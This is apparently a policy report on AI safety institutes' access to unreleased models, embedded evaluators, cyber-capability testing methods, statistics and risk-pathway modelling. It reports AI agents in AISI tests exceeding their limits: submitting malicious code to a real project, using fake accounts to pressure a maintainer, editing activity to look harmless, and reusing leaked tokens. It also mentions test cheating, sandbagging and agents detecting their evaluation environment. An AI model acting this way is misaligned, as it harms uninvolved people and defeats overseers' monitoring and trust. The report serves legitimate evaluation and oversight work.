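Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to give more organisations access, including foreign ones. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), the company did not explain there why it had left AISI out, or link the decision to AISI's July findings about misbehaviour by an earlier model, Mythos 5.

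On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until after an American review. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies", and the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier. AISI can use a model as any customer can once it is on sale, but by then it is too late to get a flaw fixed before launch.

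The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, so the real gap was probably longer. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, but they don't have to.

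The American government had already controlled access in other ways. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could get around their safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's access to American models therefore depends on the developer and on the American government, which can change its policy at short notice. A better contract with the developer would not solve this. The two governments could agree on a fixed head start for American agencies, after which the developer may share the model with AISI. A head start of a few days would partly meet the American government's stated aim, and AISI could plan around it.

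### What private evaluators have obtained

On paper, some private evaluators now have deeper access than either institute is publicly known to have. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company instead wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

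The METR team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes a further term that lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

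OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own report, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine safety controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as essential.

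Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. The table sets them beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start and length | October 2026, as continuing access | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Models and documents | About the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
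| Requests for more | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Transluce may say whether they affected its conclusions |
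| Findings on internal-only models | No general ban announced | Transluce may not publish them |

The redaction clauses differ more than they first appear to. Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to remove most of the evidence without breaching the agreement. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious limit, because studying those models is a large part of the reason to work inside a company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* partly answers this concern. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. The public will still have to trust the committee to act on any findings that aren't published.

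OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but thinks the company may be retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a fairer test of whether the company is retreating.

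An institute could reasonably ask for the terms on which Anthropic gave METR access. A developer may be more nervous about admitting government staff, especially from another country, because what they learn could reach a regulator or an intelligence agency. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

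### A checklist for an access agreement

The terms below suit an institute without legal powers. A legislature that made access compulsory would have to settle most of the same details.

| Term to ask for | What speaks for it | Sign that access is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of weeks, counted from the day the model works on the tester's systems | Setting up can use the first several days | A window of days, or a launch date that stays put when delivery is late |
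| The version that will go on sale, notice of later changes and a right to retest | More training can alter both skills and refusals | The released version differs and the tester hears about it afterwards |
| Query limits that follow from the test plan | Long tasks and rare behaviours need many runs | Ordinary customer limits |
| A normal version and one with reduced safeguards | Testers can separate what a model can do from what it refuses to do | The "reduced" version still refuses most requests |
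| The model's full written reasoning | It can show that the model suspected a test | Summaries only |
| Internal test results and risk reports | The private estimate may be less certain than the public one | The documents match what is already on the company's website |
| Named engineers to question | They know which results surprised them | Every question goes through the legal or policy team |
| Models in internal use | Harm can occur before any release | The institute first hears of a model shortly before launch |
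| No veto, fixed redaction categories, a maximum delay and the right to describe both | Readers can judge how much is missing | The company may remove anything non-public, or delay without limit |
| A written reply to each serious finding by a set date | It shows whether the test changed anything | The company thanks the tester and releases the model unchanged |
| Notice and reasons if access stops | Legislators can tell a refusal from a scheduling problem | Access lapses and neither side explains why |

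A developer may have a good reason for falling short on one of these. A young company may have no spare engineers, or a serious flaw may justify a delay for repairs. If several signs appear together, the institute should probably describe its work as a limited trial of the product and avoid the word "evaluation" in the headline. It should always publish the dates, the version and anything it asked for and did not get. Transluce plans to record its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and an institute could do the same.

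The institute has to accept duties too. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm and has since strengthened its containment and monitoring (AISI, 2026). A developer that hands over a powerful model with its safeguards removed can fairly demand proof of such protections and immediate notice when they fail. But the agreement should name the security standard, or a developer could cite vague security concerns whenever it preferred not to share a model.

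### Goodwill and deference

An institute that needs a developer's permission every few months to test unreleased models has a reason not to annoy the developer. Even without a threat from the company or any dishonesty of its own, the institute might soften a sentence, hold back an embarrassing result until after the launch, or avoid asking for the documents most likely to cause an argument.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators. It argues that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges contrasts this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have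 a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

The objection is weaker against an institute in some respects, because taxpayers fund it and a government can impose its own rules on conflicts of interest. But the developer can still revoke the institute's access, and AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests.

AISI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence that it does not defer to Anthropic. It published a report on the July incident, although the report embarrassed both AISI and Anthropic. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the news that its access could resume, it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. An institute anxious to please Anthropic would have had good reason to wait. However, this is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell whether a report's wording has been softened.

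Defenders of voluntary access can also point to results. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI, working under its agreement with the company, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, although that count does not show how many the developers fixed. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report and judged that the section's argument did not support its conclusion. METR (2026) then updated its review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match.

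These successes involved fixing a security flaw or rewriting a report, which takes a developer little effort and improves its product or reputation. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a finding called for delaying a release by several months while a competitor launched. Goodwill is likely to be least reliable in that situation. An institute can prepare by publishing, on a fixed schedule, a list of the models each developer submitted, the dates and any refusals. It then doesn't have to decide each time whether complaining is worth the damage to the relationship.

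## Testing a model and stating what the result shows

AISI's cyber tests are a good example of how an evaluation works from start to finish, because AISI has published their design and results, along with an account of one test that went badly wrong. The method is much the same for biology or deception. The international network's first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, divides the method into four parts: choosing the objective and the tests, keeping results comparable, getting the model to perform as well as it can, and running the tests with proper logs. AISI says the guide complements existing guidance from NIST.

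### The question and the tasks

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. AISI's earlier cyber ranges addressed the narrower question of whether a model, working alone, could take over a small and weakly defended company network once someone had given it a way in. Even a clear yes would cover only one step in a causal account of a disaster. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change the next step. For AISI, that decision might be whether the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) should issue a new warning to businesses.

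One of the two kinds of task AISI uses is the narrow task, which tests a specific skill in a self-contained setup. AISI has 96 of these and uses 70 to compare new models with old ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also by AISI, sorts the 70 by difficulty. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

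The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack in stages. "The Last Ones", for example, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Narrow tasks are easy to run in large numbers, but they don't test the planning that a long attack requires. Ranges do test it, but AISI has only a few. When a model stalls halfway through a range, the score doesn't show whether it lacked a hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long task.

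### Tools, effort and safeguards

A language model produces only text, so testers connect it to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the output and choose its next action. The model continues until it succeeds, stops trying or uses up its budget. AISI measures the budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

For narrow tasks, AISI usually sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which it acknowledges is low. Of the six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time within the limit but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its usual measure of progress.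 On ranges, the limit is up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks recent models would probably do better with more.

To measure a trend, testers should give every model the same modest budget. But if they want to know the worst a model could do, they should give it as much time, money and good software as a serious attacker could have. The same model can score very differently under the two budgets, so testers have to report which one they used.

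AISI also switches off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking requests. A tester has to examine the whole product to assess the version that customers get. Singapore's institute has published advice on this, including how to build realistic test environments and how to score both the outcome and the way the system reached it.

### Comparing the model with people

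AISI estimates how long a cyber expert would take to complete each narrow task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

AISI can use these times to summarise hundreds of passes and failures in one number. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so an analyst can fit a falling curve to the results and find a model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

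Choosing an 80% success rate rather than 50% greatly changes a model's time horizon. If a model solves 80% of 16-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 minutes by the 80% standard and one hour by the 50% standard. On the S-shaped curve that analysts commonly use, the model would also solve nearly a fifth of four-hour tasks, which a reader couldn't tell from either time horizon alone.

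In May 2026 AISI published a February estimate that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 5.3 if it doubles every five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found slightly slower growth.

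| Estimate | Type of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All four estimates show rapid growth, but a difference of a few months in the doubling time greatly changes how much growth occurs over a year. AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

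The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because AISI has only six that take eight hours or more, and few human timings for those. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even within the token limit. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can tell that this model's time horizon is long but not how long. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend, and in May AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

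AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, based on both narrow tasks and ranges. It gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks, then compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers the comparison on ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them. Neither figure can be very precise because developers release a major model only every few months. The true lag may also be a little shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

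### Scoring, and looking for flawed or leaked tasks

Scoring a hacking task can be simple. The tester hides a "flag", usually a string of characters, in the target system, and the model passes if it returns the right one. On a cyber range, AISI also counts the steps completed, so the results include partial progress. Written advice on a laboratory procedure is harder to score. A human or AI has to grade it, and someone then has to check that the grader is reliable.

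A model can submit the correct flag without having the skill the task was meant to test. The solution may have leaked into the model's training data, or the tester may have left the flag in a file by mistake. Models also take shortcuts, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Other flaws lower the score. If a server crashes or the instructions omit a password, every model will fail, however skilled.

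Testers find most of these problems by reading the transcripts, which record everything the model did. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks produce 350 transcripts per model, so testers need software to help. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an agent's work, decide what to read closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

A tester should also have a person solve each task by the intended route before using it on a model. Testers should recheck any task that every model fails and any solution that comes suspiciously fast. Keeping tasks private helps to prevent leaks. Canada's institute generally favours openness but recommends withholding cyber datasets, partly for this reason. An institute's scores deserve little trust if it can't say who read the transcripts and what they threw out.

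### Zero Energy and the sentence that reports it

By May 2026 AISI's two ranges were becoming too easy. A later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. AISI then built several harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC.

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to break in. A model therefore had to find a weakness that the designers and reviewers had missed.

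Two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which makes it unlikely that the network was simply left open. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

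The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run helps a defender judge how little warning an attack might give, but the median better summarizes what the model usually does.

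A fair one-sentence report would be: "On 10–13 November 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off and without human help, broke into one simulated, well-secured company network in 12 of 12 runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168." The word "pre-release" is needed because the version on sale may behave differently. Leaving out "safeguards off" would suggest that any customer could do the same, a reading that AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns against in its abstract.

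The word "one" also matters because the two Astra models' 23 successes were all on the same network, and a few overlooked weaknesses could explain every one of them. The result is strong evidence that these models can attack a network of this kind, but much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against other companies. AISI also qualifies its time horizons, stating them for a given token limit and only for tasks similar to those in its suite.

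### What a few attempts can show

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate reasonably consistent with *n* failures, a tester sets this expression equal to 5% and solves for *p*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten attempts this is about 26%, so a model that has failed ten times in a row could still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

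| Attempts | Highest true success rate consistent with no successes (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 30 | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8% |

For larger numbers of attempts, three divided by the number of attempts gives almost the same upper limit. The same reasoning gives a lower limit when every attempt succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy imply a true success rate of at least 78% on that range, at 95% confidence, so the model could still fail occasionally.

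Small samples are particularly unreliable for ranking models. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. A minister who saw only the percentages, 60% and 30%, would probably think the difference was well established.

A low success rate can still be dangerous, as the last column of the table shows, because an attacker who can try 100 times needs only one success. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500 or $119. DeepSeek's model did not get as far on The Last Ones, but repeated attempts with it are very cheap.

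But real attackers may not get 100 independent attempts, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who then block the attacker or fix the weakness. The ranges in that comparison had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a success rate measured there doesn't directly apply to a guarded network.

Repeated attempts at one task are also little help in predicting how a model will do on other tasks. A model that fails the same task 100 times may solve the next one easily. To account for this in the error bars on its time horizons, AISI randomly resamples both the tasks and the attempts 1,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time. If it resampled only the attempts, the estimate would look more precise than it is.

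### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but after a failure the tester still has to consider whether another tester would have got a different result.

Many failures occur because the tester made too little effort. GPT-5.5 had trouble with the sixth long task until AISI allowed it more tokens. In a separate study of computing budgets, AISI found that higher limits changed how capable models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. Better scaffolds, clearer instructions and working tools can have a similar effect. A report of a failure should therefore describe what the tester tried, and it is better to base the budget on what a determined attacker would use than on what is convenient for the tester.

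A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might deliberately hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or avoid misbehaviour that it would show elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI described running an AI agent called OpenClaw inside one of its closed test environments. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows how much an agent can learn about where it is, but not that models under test were hiding anything. Removing obvious clues and reading the model's reasoning both help, but neither can rule out sandbagging.

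A finding that a model cannot do a task can be correct when it is made and stop being true after the model is improved. No model had solved Cooling Tower until AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, which did. The problem lasts longer with open-weight models, because anyone can keep training them after release and the developer cannot withdraw them. Test results also go out of date as the field advances. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a six-month-old estimate of the time horizon of frontier models is too low by a factor of about 2.4.

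An institute can still use a model's failures as evidence in a risk assessment. If several independent teams with large budgets could not get the model to do a task with its safeguards off, and it also failed much easier tasks that require the same skill, it is fairly unlikely to have the capability at that moment. The assessment should then set a date or an event, such as further training, that triggers a new test. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" is accurate after a weak test as well as a strong one, so readers should check the number of attempts and the budget before they rely on it.

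### The incident in AISI's own tests

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all, and told the agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. It had switched off the cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. They stopped the related evaluations and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, the first on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

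The Mythos 5 agent behind the malicious code researched the project's maintainers, then used fake accounts to pressure one of them to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, but AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

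AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions so that an agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within the rules. A check of each task before testing should catch this kind of flaw. But the flaw can't fully explain why agents went beyond the task, because some that had everything they needed also did so.

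The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, but this percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often the model takes such actions in general. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings. It also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, or how far they believed they were still in a fictional exercise.

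Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, noted that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off developers' powerful new tools. That explanation fits AISI's case poorly, because several of the causes AISI identified were its own choices, and it conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. AISI does seem to have been slow to warn OpenAI, which says AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after the alert. AISI may have needed some of that time to find out which models were involved, but developers would reasonably want a first warning sooner.

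Other evaluators made similar mistakes. Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. On 1 October, about two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most evaluation activity, and that the three changes it had promised were in place:

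- AISI now has tighter controls on what agents can reach on the internet, and staff have to justify giving them access.
- Monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs, so that AISI can flag or block an action outside the task. The system that raised the alarm in July was a general one that caught the activity only after it had happened.
- AISI has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had promised to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, to limit in advance what such a model could do, and to check that each task is solvable by the intended route.

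The new controls make the tests safer but could also make them less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed, and AISI would then underestimate the risk. An institute can reduce this problem by stocking the closed network with the tools and documents an agent is likely to need, though it won't anticipate everything. It should at least state in its report which parts of the internet the agent could reach.

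AISI can use simulations to study the misbehaviour itself without exposing anyone outside them to harm. In late September it reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra could attempt a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. The model attempted these attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

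## Writing an engineering account of how a catastrophe could happen

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's hardest simulated network, but that result doesn't show how an attack on a real power company would unfold or how long the power would be out. To work that out, an institute has to write a risk pathway, a step-by-step causal account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, including the conditions each step needs. A barrier is anything that can stop the pathway at a given step, such as a filter on the model or an engineer who refuses a strange request.

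A test score is evidence about one step in a pathway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. How much risk a capability adds depends on what currently limits the harm. If a criminal group already writes good malware but rarely gets into well-run networks, a model that writes better malware adds little risk, while one that is only fairly good at getting in could add a lot. The step that limits the whole pathway is its bottleneck, and an institute that has identified it can aim its next test there.

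The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written for governments by more than 100 experts, describes a related problem, the "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. A pathway lists the assumptions needed to infer real-world risk from those results, but it doesn't make the results more predictive.

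### Working backwards from the harm

The writer starts by defining an end state specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. For example, the writer could use "more than a million people lose power for over three days" instead of "AI disrupts the grid", which is too loose.

A specific end state can leave out other routes to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, defines its worst outcomes first and then splits their total probability in two:

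P(worst outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(worst outcome without that catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all the worst outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. The last term covers slower routes, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. An analyst who studies only sudden disasters has in effect set that term to zero, and should state this assumption. The paper puts no numbers into the formula, so it is mainly useful for checking what an assessment omits.

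The writer works backwards from the end state, asking at each point what must have happened just before. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate it. They leave out steps that would merely help an attacker or would count the same failure twice.

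Splitting an estimate into parts has drawbacks. An expert who estimates overall whether a hostile state could get into a network can draw on everything states are known to have done, but a modeller who lists particular ways in will miss some real ones. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the separate parts, so the combined figure may not match any attack they had in mind.

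The account needs to state the conditions each step depends on. For severe loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three: the AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity. An account that establishes only the ability is incomplete. Deployment is often the easiest condition to change, because a company can decide tomorrow that an agent may draft orders but not send them.

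For each barrier, the writer should record who maintains it and what it relies on, because two barriers that rely on the same data or employee can fail together. The writer should give little weight to a barrier that nobody maintains, such as the expectation that society would adapt.

Every number then needs a source and a range. Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find problems with each. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists but not how often people would use it. Incident records rarely show what the AI contributed. Experts can fill the gaps, but they struggle without data to start from. If the writer labels each figure by its type of evidence, a reader can see when a reassuring total depends on a guess.

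Finally, the writer states what observation would change the estimate. This requires a specific prediction, because almost any data could fit a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Suppose a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the yearly damage from some kind of attack by ten. If consistent records then show no increase, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model and review it.

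### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree is one of two standard diagrams engineers use for this work. It starts with an initiating event and moves forward in time, branching at each barrier depending on whether the barrier works. The probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it, provided that each takes into account everything that has already happened on that path.

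A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failures are joined by AND gates, where all of them must occur, or OR gates, where one is enough. If two failures are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined probability is *p* × *q* at an AND gate and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) at an OR gate. An engineer can use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of failures that would cause the event. A set with only one member is a single point of failure.

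*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how modellers usually combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree sets out the sequence of events, and a fault tree for each safety system in it gives the probability that the system fails.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance on its grid. The end state is a repair crew starting work on a live power line. This happens only if the agent issues an order that wrongly treats the line as switched off and every barrier fails to catch the mistake. Suppose the agent issues such an order once every two years on average.

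| Barrier | Chance it fails | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks the order against the network map | 0.1 | The map |
| A control-room engineer reviews the order | 0.2 | The map, and time to read it |
| A simulation predicts which lines will be live | 0.1 | The map |
| The crew tests the line for voltage | 0.05 | A working tester and a crew that uses it |

The voltage test fails if the tester is faulty (probability 0.01) or the crew skips it (0.04). A small fault tree combines these with an OR gate, which gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.05.

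If the barriers are independent, the yearly rate of accidents is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005

This is one accident in 20,000 years, and the company might well stop worrying.

However, the software check, the engineer and the simulation all use the same map. Suppose 5% of the dangerous orders arise because the map itself is wrong and shows a live line as switched off. For these orders only the voltage test can help. For the other 95%, the barriers fail independently, as before. The yearly rate becomes

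0.5 × (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0013

This is about one accident in 770 years, some 26 times the earlier figure.

| Dangerous orders a year | Independent barriers | 5% come from a wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by the agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Past the software check | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| Past the engineer too | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Past the simulation too | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Past the voltage test too | 0.00005 | 0.0013 |

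Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It accounts for about 96% of the risk in the last column, and it changes what the company should spend money on. With the shared map, halving the engineer's error rate cuts the risk by less than 2%, though it would halve the risk if the barriers were independent. Halving the number of orders that come from map errors cuts the risk by 48%.

The company can look for evidence of a shared cause by planting false orders in a drill. Out of 100 false orders, about two would get past both the software check and the engineer if the two failed independently, and about seven would if their failures had a shared cause. The drill has to imitate mistakes the agent really makes, including those that start with a bad map, or it will miss the problem. The company should also log real dangerous orders. If the true rate were 0.5 a year, the chance of six or more in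 four years would be less than 2%, so that many should make the company raise its estimate.

AI can also introduce shared causes of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it, and that separately developed models may share weaknesses. If the software check and the simulation ran on the same AI model as the scheduling agent, an assessor would need strong evidence before treating them as independent.

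### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

American nuclear engineers faced these problems in the 1970s, in a study known as WASH-1400. In August 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it was studying the risk of reactor accidents. The commission wanted a basis for advising on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay after an accident. Existing estimates were little help. In 1957 the commission had put the chance of a major accident somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

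Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he believed he could calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and add them up. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the commission, came to accept the idea, though he worried about starting before anyone knew how to do it properly.

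The team examined two plants in detail, including Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (the regulator's history of the study is Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). The team drew event trees from initiating events such as a broken pipe, and fault trees for the safety systems that should respond. It added failure rates for equipment and operators, then estimated how much radiation each type of accident would release and how it would affect people nearby. Its central estimate for a melted core was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

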